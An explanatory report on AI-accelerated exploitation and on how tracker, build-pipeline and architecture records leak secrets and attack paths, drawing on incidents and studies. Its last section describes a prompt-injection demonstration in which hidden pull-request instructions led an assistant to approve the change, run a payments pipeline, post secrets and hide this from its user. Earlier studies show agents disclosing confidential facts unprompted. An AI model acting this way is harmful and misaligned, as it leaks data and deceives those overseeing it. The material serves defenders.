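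Keeping source code private helps less than it used to. In a second test, the same models worked from compiled Windows programs, without source code, on 21 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Many teams use similar judgements to decide which bugs can wait. A low rating made a year ago, with human attackers in mind, may no longer justify leaving a bug unfixed or letting the whole company read its report.

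Anthropic sells these models, and its researchers chose the tests, but others have reported similar speeds. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security researcher Anand describes turning a patch for React, a popular web framework, into an exploit in half an hour. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, about 90 minutes after the emergency patch was released on 17 July. It isn't clear whether those attackers used AI, but the case shows how little time defenders can now expect.

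AI also makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same bug. When Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers complete purchases without paying, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sometimes receive reports of the same bug from several researchers on the same day. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026) welcomed the idea with some reservations in *Documentation*, a message to the developers' mailing list. The kernel documentation now includes a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI's help "must treat it as public".

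Other maintainers are losing faith in embargoes, the agreed periods for keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied to a colleague who was tempted to abandon embargoes for any bug found with a language model. Coopersmith said the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree.

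Restricting bug reports is still useful, even if an attacker with a good model could find the flaws without them. For open-source software, where everyone can search the same code, a report saves an attacker the work of searching and of sorting real flaws from false alarms. Restriction matters more for a company's internal systems, because an outsider often has neither the code nor a copy of the program to test. The bug report may then be the only practical way to learn about the flaw.

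Trackers are receiving more reports of serious flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

Published vulnerabilities may be only part of the total. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, companies use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, noted in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities in the project's status report had been patched. He found the data odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details, so the true proportion patched is uncertain. But if he is even roughly right, most of those flaws were still open, and instructions for reproducing many of them were probably in issue trackers.

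## What build pipelines reveal

After the billing team merges its fix for the invoicing bug, a build pipeline tests the new code and installs it on the company's servers. The pipeline needs logins to do this and records nearly everything it does. Those records describe how the company releases software and sometimes contain the logins.

### One pipeline run, part by part

Most of the research covers GitHub's pipelines, so it helps to know GitHub's terms. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow as a pipeline that developers define in a text file in the repository. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps. A step is either a single command or a call to an action, which is a reusable component, often from someone else's repository. Each job automatically gets a token for its repository.

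The job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft, a runner may also receive cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and data from issues and pull requests.

The table uses invented details to show what one run might leave behind when it deploys the invoicing fix. In Azure DevOps, a service connection is a stored login to an outside system.

| Part | What a reader sees | What a reader could infer |
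|---|---|---|
| Definition file | The steps in order, including a security scan whose failure does not stop the release | Which check is optional |
| Variables | Ordinary settings in full, but only the names of secrets | Which systems have passwords worth stealing |
| Service connections | The name and type of each stored login | Which pipelines can change the live system |
| Logs | The output of each command, with server addresses and software versions | The layout of the internal network, and which components are out of date |
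| Test results | Two tests of invoice access that the team has skipped | Where the fix may be incomplete |
| Artifacts, the files a build produces | The packaged program and a configuration file | How the program works, even without the source code |
| Deployment targets | Servers called "staging" and "eu-live-2", and who approves releases to each | Which server holds customers' data, and whom to deceive |
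| History | The time, result and author of 300 earlier runs | When the team releases, and whether the fix is live yet |

Inferences can be wrong. For example, the server called "eu-live-2" might have been retired last year. The run history makes such inferences much more reliable. If every approved release this month went to that server, it is almost certainly production. If the security scan failed in 40 of the last 50 runs and the team deployed all 40 anyway, the scan is optional in practice, even if company policy requires it.

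Some of these details help an attacker who has no password. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* describes public build logs that contained internal network names, IP address ranges and software package names. If a build depends on a package that nobody has registered in the public catalogue, an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the build to download it.

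### How secrets get into logs

A pipeline usually passes secrets to its steps as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read. These secrets can accidentally end up in the log. A developer who is debugging might add a command that lists every environment variable, or a database tool that can't connect might print an error message with the full address it tried, including the password.

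People also turn on more detailed logging when a build keeps failing, so the logs most likely to contain a secret are often the ones a developer asks an assistant to explain.

Build platforms usually protect secrets in logs by masking them. The runner keeps a list of the secret values it has received, searches each line of output for them and replaces any match with asterisks before saving the line. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, compared five build platforms and found that GitHub, GitLab, CircleCI and Travis CI masked secrets by default, while Jenkins needed a plugin.

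Masking looks for known strings, so it can miss a secret that a program has rewritten. If a password is "rain&tea", the runner hides that string wherever it appears in the log. But software has to write the ampersand as "%26" in a web address, so a logged address contains "rain%26tea", which doesn't match. Some runners also search for common encodings, but no list can cover every way of splitting, compressing or encoding a value.

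Masking also misses any secret that isn't on the runner's list, such as a temporary login that a script obtained during the job or a password that somebody typed into an ordinary setting. Masking normally covers only the log, so a password in a saved configuration file or test report stays readable.

Developers sometimes put secrets directly in the definition file. Koishybayev and colleagues contacted the owners of 333 repositories that seemed to have done this. Most never replied, and only 11 confirmed an accidental leak and fixed it. Some of the others had included a token deliberately. They used a tool that needed the token to work on outsiders' pull requests, and GitHub withholds stored secrets from the pipelines those pull requests start.

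The consulting company Accenture may be a recent case of secrets stored alongside code. In July 2026, a hacker calling themselves 888 offered 35 GB of its data for sale, supposedly including source code, configuration files, private keys and Azure access tokens. *Accenture Confirms Security Incident After Hacker Claims Data Haul* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a screenshot from the hacker showed them copying an Azure DevOps repository. Accenture confirmed an "isolated matter" and said it had fixed the source, but it would not say what the hacker took, so the list of credentials remains the hacker's unconfirmed claim.

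### What researchers found in public logs

The best evidence on how often masking fails comes from Travis CI, a build service that made its free users' logs public. It numbered the logs in sequence, so anyone could request one after another without an account. In 2022, Aqua Security estimated that about 770 million logs were available this way, the oldest from 2013.

The researchers requested logs for a random sample of about 8 million log numbers and found around 73,000 tokens, passwords and other credentials. Only about 42% of requests returned a log, so they found roughly one credential for every 46 logs. When the researchers told the companies whose services the credentials unlocked, some confirmed that at least half still worked. Travis CI replied that public access to the logs was "by design".

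Travis CI had masked most of the tokens. It often hid the value of a variable called "github_token" but missed about 20 variations on that name. This suggests that its masking depended partly on variable names, which is even less reliable than searching for the value.

A year later, Travis CI had improved a great deal. In *Does Travis CI leak secrets in 2023?*, Rahal (2023) reports downloading all 4.7 million public logs from the previous year and finding only 80 different secrets that still worked. By then the service was deleting logs after 365 days and scanning new ones for text that looked like a secret.

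The two studies counted different things, since Aqua Security included credentials that may have been duplicates or no longer worked. But even if only a tenth of its 73,000 were unique and working, the rate still fell by a factor of more than 100. Deleting old logs probably caused much of the drop, because many companies take years to replace a leaked secret.

The 80 remaining secrets appeared in 6,690 logs, or about 84 logs each. The same projects printed the same credentials on every run. Rahal traced most of the leaks to a setting that displays environment variables. Somebody had probably switched it on. Most of the other leaked secrets were inside JSON, a format for structured data, where the scanner failed to recognise them.

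These logs were public, and researchers had been searching them for years. Nobody has published a comparable count for companies' private logs. Private logs could well be worse, since a developer who thinks only colleagues will read a log has less reason to worry about what it contains.

### Which steps can read a secret

A secret can also leak because the wrong part of the pipeline has access to it. To find out how common this was on GitHub, Koishybayev and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories and examined how the runner handled secrets.

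The runner decrypted the secrets for a job and stored them in a file that every step could read. A developer might give a password only to the step that deploys the program, but an action that checks spelling earlier in the same job could read it too. Of the five platforms studied, only GitLab restricted a secret to the steps meant to have it.

Developers had passed secrets directly to about 4,500 outside actions, and about 5,700 could read secrets through the shared file. GitHub had verified the creators of only 53 of those 5,700. When the researchers reported the problem, GitHub said the behaviour was intentional but that it planned to restrict access.

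The study's best-known figure is that 99.8% of workflows had more access than they needed, because they could change the repository as well as read it. This was mainly because GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and only 0.2% of them changed the permissions. The data end in July 2021, and by 2025 GitGuardian was describing the automatic token as "very restrictive" by default, so the figure is no longer a good guide to new projects.

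GitHub still sets the automatic token's permissions for a whole job. *Granite* (2025) presents a tool that sets them separately for each step. In tests on real workflows, the tool blocked attacks that misused the token, and it did not slow the pipelines too much. It does not yet control access to other secrets, such as a cloud password.

The 2022 study also found a weakness in how developers choose a version of a third-party action. Most use a tag, a label such as "v2", which the action's owner can later move to different code. Only about 1% of references to third-party actions used the safer method, a commit hash, which identifies one exact version.

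### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a change has touched. The attacker pointed the action's movable tags at malicious code, which wrote secrets from many companies' pipelines into those pipelines' logs. According to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), more than 23,000 repositories used the action.

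The attacker had stolen a token that could change the action's repository. They added malicious code and moved all the version tags to point to it. Any pipeline that used one of those tags ran the attacker's code, which copied secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the log. The code encoded each secret twice before printing it, so masking did not hide it. On a public project, anyone could copy the text and decode it in seconds.

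CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists cloud access keys, personal GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. Far fewer than 23,000 projects lost secrets, mainly because most pipelines didn't run during the attack.

GitGuardian searched for recent users of the action and found 1,104 runs in the relevant period, and 276 of them showed signs of exploitation. The true number may be higher, because owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs. SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* reports that the security company Endor Labs separately counted 218 repositories that had leaked secrets.

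GitGuardian found 603 exposed secrets, including 466 temporary GitHub tokens, which expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm that only 1% still worked, and it credits owners with reacting quickly. The longer-lasting secrets included Jira tokens, so someone who read a build log might also have been able to get into the owner's Jira tracker.

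The public leak may not have been the attacker's main aim. Unit 42 found that the attacker had first targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Less than two hours before the wider attack, the attacker obtained a token that allowed changes to one of Coinbase's open-source projects, but failed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish any packages.

Private projects were safer, but Legit Security pointed out that contractors and other outside collaborators who could read the build logs might have obtained secrets they had no permission to see. An assistant that uses a contractor's login can read the same logs. If the contractor asks about a strange block of text in one, the assistant may decode it and include the password in its answer, even if the contractor only wanted to know why the build failed.

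Developers seem to have become somewhat more careful about tags since 2021. In GitGuardian's data, about 30% of recent changes to files using this action named an exact commit. That figure is probably too high for projects in general, because automatic update tools often edit such references and each edit counts as a change. Kubo, Kanei and colleagues studied 338,812 public repositories and surveyed more than 100 developers for *Action Required*, and still describe the use of GitHub's recommended security practices as alarmingly low.

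### Reading a pipeline and running it

Permission to read a pipeline lets someone see what earlier runs left behind, while permission to run it lets them use the pipeline's logins. The two permissions are easy to confuse because they often appear on the same screen, under the same heading. Companies have a good reason to let developers start pipelines that use passwords they cannot see, since this lets developers release software without handling the passwords.

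| Permission | What it allows | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Read runs | Viewing logs, test results and history | Only secrets that have leaked into a log or file |
| Start a pipeline unchanged | Building, publishing or deploying software with the pipeline's logins | Use of the secrets, normally without seeing them |
| Change the definition and run it | Running almost any command on the runner | Any secret that the pipeline may use |

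On all five platforms that Koishybayev and colleagues compared, the file that defines the pipeline is stored in the repository with the code. Anyone who can commit to the repository can often change what the pipeline does, and the commit may also start it. In their sample, 62.5% of workflows ran automatically when somebody pushed code. Blocking an assistant's tool for starting pipelines therefore achieves little if the assistant can still commit code to a branch that triggers one.

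In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe an automated tool they have tracked since September 2026. It uses stolen GitHub tokens to add a workflow to every repository each token can reach. The workflow prints the repository's secrets into its own log, and the tool downloads the log and deletes the run seconds later. An attacker whose token can't read stored secrets directly can still obtain them this way if the token has permission to add a workflow.

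The researchers recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted from over 850 compromised accounts. A recent GitHub control has stopped the attack in public repositories, but the attack has succeeded in some private and enterprise ones. Private projects are therefore less safe than public ones, contrary to the usual assumption, at least against someone who already has an employee's token.

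The second campaign was larger. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, testing which ones they could change. At least 1,835 repositories then ran the attackers' code, which searched for cloud logins, keys for AI services and other credentials. The code also altered cloud settings so that the attackers could keep access after the victims changed their passwords.

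Microsoft's connector for Azure DevOps groups its tools for reading build logs with those for starting pipelines. A developer who only wants help with failed builds may therefore also be letting the assistant deploy software.

This could cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose a release fails because a server took too long to respond, and the developer asks the assistant to fix the problem. The assistant might reasonably run the pipeline again. But if the pipeline always deploys the newest code, the second run could release a change that a colleague merged in the meantime and meant to hold back until Monday.

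Permissions on the token are a firmer limit than the choice of tools, because they still apply if the assistant calls the system another way. Azure DevOps lets a developer create a token that can read builds but not start them. GitHub also separates reading from writing, but its write permission for pipelines covers both starting runs and deleting their logs. In both of the 2026 campaigns, the attackers deleted logs to hide what they had done, sometimes within a minute. To investigate such an attack, or a mistake by its own assistant, a company needs a copy of the logs that the same token cannot reach.

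## What architecture documentation reveals, and what search can combine

A build log lists the servers that one release touched. Architecture documentation explains how those servers depend on each other, which ones trust each other and what staff should do when one fails. Engineers write it so that new colleagues can understand a complex system within days. An intruder also starts out knowing almost nothing about the system and needs much the same explanation.

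### From network diagrams to accepted risks

The invoicing company's network diagram might show that the public website can send requests to the invoice service, and that the invoice service can read the payments database. Each arrow stands for a trust relation, meaning one system accepts requests from another. Someone who has broken into the website would know from the diagram to try the invoice service next. Without it, they would have to probe the network, which can cause failed connections that security teams watch for.

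A service catalogue lists a company's programs and records which team owns each one, which other programs it depends on and how serious an outage would be. Engineers use the seriousness rating to prioritise repairs, but it could also help an extortionist choose which programs to attack.

Recovery instructions in runbooks are especially useful to an intruder. An engineer restoring a payments database needs to know where the backups are, which account can restore them and who can grant emergency access at night. Ransomware gangs often try to destroy a company's backups before encrypting its data and demanding payment to unlock it. Emergency procedures also tend to skip the usual approvals, because waiting for them would prolong the outage.

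A threat model is a document in which engineers describe how someone could attack their system and what would stop the attack. They mark some attacks "accepted risk", which means the company knows about the weakness and has decided not to fix it, perhaps because the repair would cost too much. A team will probably fix a bug in the tracker eventually, but an accepted risk can stay open for years. Records of design decisions contain similar admissions, such as a note that internal services share one password because separate ones would have delayed the launch.

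Much of this documentation is out of date, which gives the company a little unintended protection, but an assistant can check an old diagram against recent pipeline runs.

### Instruction files for agents

Developers now write a new kind of documentation for coding agents. An agent usually starts a session with no information about the project, so developers add an instruction file to the repository, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for the agent to load. The file typically explains where the main parts of the code are, how to build and test them, and what the agent should leave alone. Developers have a reason to keep it short because it takes up space in the context window, and it may be the best summary of the codebase that exists.

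The warnings in a repository's instruction file for AI agents can reveal the most. If a developer has written that agents must never run the refund tests against "eu-live-2", a reader can guess that those tests move real money. The file is also stored with the code, so a contractor who copies the repository gets its summary of refunds, even though the company may restrict the wiki page on refunds to the billing team. A separate danger is that someone who can edit the file can use it to steer agents.

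### Red Hat and F5

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists this kind of theft as Data from Information Repositories. The entry covers intruders who search wikis, code repositories and similar collections for material that helps them advance their attack. Examples of such material include network diagrams, technical documentation, test credentials and project schedules. Confluence has its own sub-entry. Two companies disclosed large thefts of this kind in October 2025.

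The first was Red Hat, which makes Linux and other business software and has a consulting division that helps customers set it up. Attackers calling themselves the Crimson Collective copied data from a GitLab server that the consultants used. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, puts the theft at about 570 GB of compressed data from more than 28,000 repositories, including around 800 Customer Engagement Reports, in which consultants described their customers' systems. According to FINRA, the reports contained infrastructure details, configuration data and authentication tokens that someone could use to break into the customers' networks. Techzine reports that the attackers published a list of customer reports from 2020 to 2025 that named companies such as Bank of America, T-Mobile and Walmart.

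Red Hat's *Security update* confirms the copying but gives a milder account of what was on the server: project specifications, code snippets, internal communications about consulting work and some business contact details. Red Hat presented these only as examples, so its list doesn't rule out the items FINRA listed. It didn't give figures for how much was stolen.

The customers could do little to prevent this, because the description of their networks was on a server they didn't control. FINRA found that the breach seemed to have affected a "material number" of its members' vendors, so a broker might have been exposed through a consultant to one of its vendors.

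F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct traffic to a company's applications and control who can use them. It learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a government were in its systems, and it disclosed this on 15 October, after the US Department of Justice approved a delay. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the US securities regulator, describes long-term access to the environment where it develops BIG-IP and to its "engineering knowledge management platform". The intruders took parts of the source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. Some files from the knowledge platform described how a small percentage of customers had set up their products.

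A week later, in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, described the customer data as mainly internal notes about dealings with customers, including troubleshooting and bug-fix material. A troubleshooting note could well record which software version a bank runs and which protection it had to switch off. He also admitted that the company's controls had been "uneven".

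FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, quotes the American cybersecurity agency's warning that the intruders could use the stolen source code to look for further flaws and develop exploits for particular targets. The agency called them an "imminent threat" to federal networks using F5 products. F5 found no sign that the intruders had changed its code or its build pipelines.

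On the day of the disclosure, F5 published an advisory on a flaw, CVE-2025-53521, that it thought could only make a BIG-IP system stop working. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems* (2026) reports that F5 concluded in March 2026 that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on the system, and that some were already doing so. The severity score rose to 9.8 out of 10, from the 7.5 recorded in *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC. No public evidence ties these attacks to the stolen files, and F5's October patch works against them. Still, F5's first rating is another example of why a low severity score is a poor reason to leave a bug report open to all staff.

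### What Cloudflare's intruder read

Neither Red Hat nor F5 has published a list of what the intruders looked at. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites through a global network, has come much closer. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains how an intruder got into Cloudflare's wiki and tracker, what they searched for and how much they opened.

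In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, which handles logins for Cloudflare, and stole thousands of Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four because staff believed nobody used them. One was a token for Moveworks, a workplace chatbot, and it gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software. Another was a service account for Smartsheet, a planning tool, with administrator rights in Jira.

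The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and got into Jira and Confluence a day later. They searched Confluence for terms such as "remote access", "secret" and "token", and for the names of remote-access programs. In Jira they viewed tickets about vulnerabilities, replacing secrets and bypassing two-factor authentication. They also read about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, which could have shown them how much the company knew about the theft that had let them in.

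| Records | Total | Opened | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira tickets | 2,059,357 | 36 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Wiki pages | 194,100 | 202 | 1 in 960 |
| Code repositories | 11,904 | 120 | 1 in 99 |

On 16 November the intruder created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that they could return if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. On 22 November they used a Jira plugin to install remote-control software on the Atlassian server. From there they tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in use. Over the next day they viewed the 120 repositories and packed 76 of them for download. Almost all of the 76 dealt with subjects such as backups, remote access, identity and management of the global network. Cloudflare could not confirm that the files had left the server, so it assumed they had.

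The intruder had read about secrets and remote access for eight days without setting off an alert. On 23 November they added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. This change in permissions triggered an automated alert, which reached the security team two minutes later, and staff disabled the account within 40 minutes.

Cloudflare found no evidence that the intruder had reached customer data or the global network, and the security company CrowdStrike reached the same conclusion in an outside investigation. Cloudflare's staff still replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. They also replaced the São Paulo equipment, even though its manufacturers had inspected it and found nothing wrong. A large part of the technical staff worked on the clean-up until 5 January.

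Prince and colleagues say they wanted to stop the intruder from using technical knowledge of the network to get back in. That knowledge is harder to deal with than a stolen password, because Cloudflare could replace every credential in a few weeks but could not redesign its network in that time. It had to make what the intruder had learned useless.

### Three records and a payments database

The Cloudflare intruder chose obviously sensitive pages. Records that look harmless can also reveal something sensitive when combined, as in this invented example from the invoicing company.

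| Record | Content | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The nightly report job keeps the password for an account called "svc-recon" in a file on its server, and the team plans to move it next quarter | Which server it is, and what the account can open |
| Build log | The pipeline installed the report job on "rpt-04", a server where all developers can log in | That the server holds a password |
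| Diagram | The payments database accepts logins from "svc-recon" | Where anyone could find the password |

Together, the records show that anyone with a developer's login can probably get into the payments database through rpt-04. Nobody wrote this down, and perhaps nobody at the company has noticed it.

An assistant could find the path in three searches by following names from one record to the next. Asked which accounts can read the payments database, it would find the diagram and the name "svc-recon". A search for that name would turn up the ticket, which mentions the report job, and a search for the job would turn up the build log. The assistant could still be wrong, for example if someone moved the password last week and forgot to close the ticket. The security team could ask the same question and close the path before anyone else found it.

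Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define it for assistants by three conditions. The conclusion, S, must be sensitive. No single result that the assistant retrieves may be enough to support S. Some set of two or more results must be enough:

{o} does not support S, for every single result o

M supports S, for some set M of at least two results

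They define depth as the smallest number of results that both complete the user's task and reveal S. If answering the developer's question requires all three records, the payments path has a depth of three.

A company cannot prevent this by reviewing records one at a time, because each would pass. Nor can it review every combination, because even a modest collection of 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three.

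### Could the user have found it anyway?

The developer in this example could have opened all three records in a browser. One could therefore argue that the assistant disclosed nothing the developer couldn't already read, and that a connector is safe if it respects the user's permissions. The same argument supports permission-aware enterprise search, which companies used long before they had assistants. It is correct for any single record. If a developer shouldn't see the ticket, the company should change the ticket's permissions, because blocking the assistant would leave the ticket readable in Jira.

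But the effort of searching was part of the protection too, and here someone would also have had to notice how three records fitted together. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents remove this kind of barrier in a related problem, identifying the person behind an anonymous record. It revisited a 2008 case in which researchers used a purpose-built method to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to individual people.

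Ko and colleagues gave agents 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few slightly altered ratings from one of the users. With eight ratings, the 2008 method already picked the right history about 98% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method, or 60.2% with a looser setting. Claude 4.5 succeeded in 53.3%, less than the 2008 method in either setting. The bigger change is that the agents needed only general instructions in plain English, while the 2008 method needed experts to design a scoring formula.

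In a second test, Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks that didn't ask them to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. If the same happens with engineering records, a developer who asks an innocent question about the report job could get the path to the payments database in the answer.

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on material closer to a company's wiki than film ratings are. Its 140 questions were about research projects with records in 15 Slack channels, 14 GitHub repositories and nine Google Docs. People and AI agents had created the records by working on real research ideas. The best system, built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored about 80%. Four others scored between 70% and 74%, and the rest scored below 66%.

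Twenty of the questions were about things that no single message revealed, such as which team member was leaving the work to others, because the signs were spread over long conversations. The best agents got 83% of these right. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 42%, and its successor Opus 5.5, running in the same coding tool, got 73%. A few lucky guesses could shift a score based on 20 questions, but the gap between the two models' overall scores is almost the same. Scattering information therefore gives less protection with each generation of models.

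Agents also did better, by 7.85% on average, when they had the Slack messages as ordinary files than when they went through a connector. This would help whoever holds the stolen Red Hat repositories. They could have an agent search all of them, and Red Hat would have no access log to check afterwards.

Some questions put to the agents rested on a false assumption, for example about a fault that had never occurred. GPT models often responded with a definite answer about something else and mentioned the mismatch only at the end. This weakness might frustrate an intruder, who could misremember a server's name and get a confident description of the wrong server.

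Cloudflare's case suggests that the effort of searching was already a weak barrier to a skilled attacker. The intruder used keyword search and 238 tickets and pages to learn a good deal about how to move around the network. Assistants probably make more difference to people who would never have made that effort, such as a curious employee or a petty criminal who has bought a stolen login. They may also shorten the search. The intruder had eight days in which to make a mistake at Cloudflare, but an agent might read as much in minutes.

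### Experiments on workplace confidentiality

The argument that the user could already read everything also holds only if the answer stays with the user. But assistants often write for other readers, such as a manager who wants a status report or a customer waiting for news of a fault.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to look up information and pass it on to another person. Each task normally included four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get. The confidential material included vulnerability assessments, system configurations and incident reports, as well as legal, staff and financial records. The nine models disclosed at least one confidential fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 27.8%.

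DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also passed on only 53% of the facts that the recipient needed, so some of its low leakage came from doing the task poorly. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones did the task better and leaked more. Agents also leaked more in reports to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

GPT-5's rate nearly doubled when the user listed relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones. A developer who tells an assistant to use the incident page and the threat model for a summary does the same thing. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's rate to 21.3%, but the share of necessary facts that it passed on also fell, from 93% to 81%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may disclose less sensitive information.

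In those tasks each fact was confidential by itself. Qiao and colleagues tested conclusions that an agent could reach only by combining results, as in the payments example, though most of the conclusions were about people. Six models were given 1,000 invented tasks. They completed 98.0% of them and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, even though the user hadn't asked for it and the task didn't require it. Spreading the information across more results didn't protect it. The disclosure rate was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results and 93.4% when it depended on five.

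These rates are much too high to use as an estimate for real offices, because the researchers designed every task so that the results an agent needed for its work also contained the pieces of the secret. The tests are better evidence that instructions don't solve the problem. The researchers also tested four of the models with reasoning switched on, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. With reasoning on and the most effective of three privacy instructions, these models still disclosed the conclusion in 69.8% of tasks.

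An assistant that searches the web can also leak facts before it answers anyone, because the search engine's operator sees its queries. If a developer's assistant looks up a series of error messages with version numbers, its queries reveal which software the developer's company runs and what is wrong with it.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measured this kind of leak with 1,001 research questions, most of which required both private company documents and the web. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic and then for something else that had reached 15%. Anyone who saw those searches could guess that the growth was 15%. To measure how often such guesses succeed, the researchers had a second model try to infer private facts from the web queries alone.

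With a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the agent, the observer learned something private in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to find more answers raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it also raised this leakage rate to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more. When the training also penalised queries that revealed private information, the leakage rate was 6.5% and the success rate was 58.1%. The agent trained this way still searched the web more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%.

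The observer saw every query in order, which is close to the worst case. A stronger model acting as the observer recovered about twice as much from the retrained agent, but still far less than before the training. Gurung and colleagues then added a filter that removed every name from a query before it left the company. The filter and the training together reduced leakage to 1.1%, but the agent's success rate dropped to 52.6%.

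## Instructions planted in issues, pull requests and comments

In the experiments on web searches, agents leaked private facts although nobody had asked them to. An attacker who can write in a company's tracker or code review tool can add instructions telling an assistant to leak such facts. An assistant that reads this text to summarise a bug or review a change may follow the instructions, using permissions the attacker doesn't have.

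### The confused deputy

An assistant that does this is a confused deputy, a term that PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* traces to Hardy (1988). Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory that held the billing records. Customers could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, which the customer had no permission to change.

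The access checks all worked. They confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but did not check who had chosen the file.

An assistant is easier to confuse than a compiler because a language model can take direction from any sentence it reads. Hardy's customer could influence the compiler only through a file name, and a programmer could have added a check on that one input.

Giving each user their own login, as DORA recommends, prevents the mix-ups a shared account can cause. It doesn't stop planted instructions, because the assistant follows them using the login of the person it is helping, so Jira or Azure DevOps receives a valid request from that person.

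### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see it. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but an assistant that can't send data out could still approve a bad change or start a pipeline.

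Comments in a tracker or code review tool can be used to send data out, even if a company blocks the obvious routes of email and web requests. Everyone who can open a work item or pull request can read the comments on it.

| Condition | Azure DevOps | Jira with a customer help desk | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Wiki pages and pipelines in other projects | Internal tickets | Private repositories |
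| Untrusted text | A pull request from a contributor to one project | A customer's support request | An issue on a public project, from any GitHub account |
| Way out | A comment on the same pull request | A reply on the same request | A public comment |

The attack therefore needs only one connector with one login. The stolen text moves from one page of Azure DevOps to another, so a firewall that monitors data leaving the company would not detect it.

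### The Azure DevOps demonstration

On 21 July 2026 the security company Manifold published an attack of this kind on Microsoft's connector for Azure DevOps. Its researcher, Francisco Rosales, posed as a contributor with access to a single project. He opened an ordinary-looking pull request with instructions in an HTML comment in its description. As on GitHub, such comments don't appear on the web page, but an assistant receives them.

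A reviewer with access to more projects then asked an AI assistant to review the pull request. The assistant fetched the description, including the hidden instructions to approve the change, run a release pipeline in a separate payments project and open a wiki page there that held production secrets. The assistant was then supposed to post the page's contents as a comment on the pull request and leave all of this out of its summary to the reviewer.

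*Invisible Ink* reports that the assistant followed all the instructions it was given. Rosales had no rights in the payments project, but he could read the comment on his own pull request. Manifold got the same result with two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

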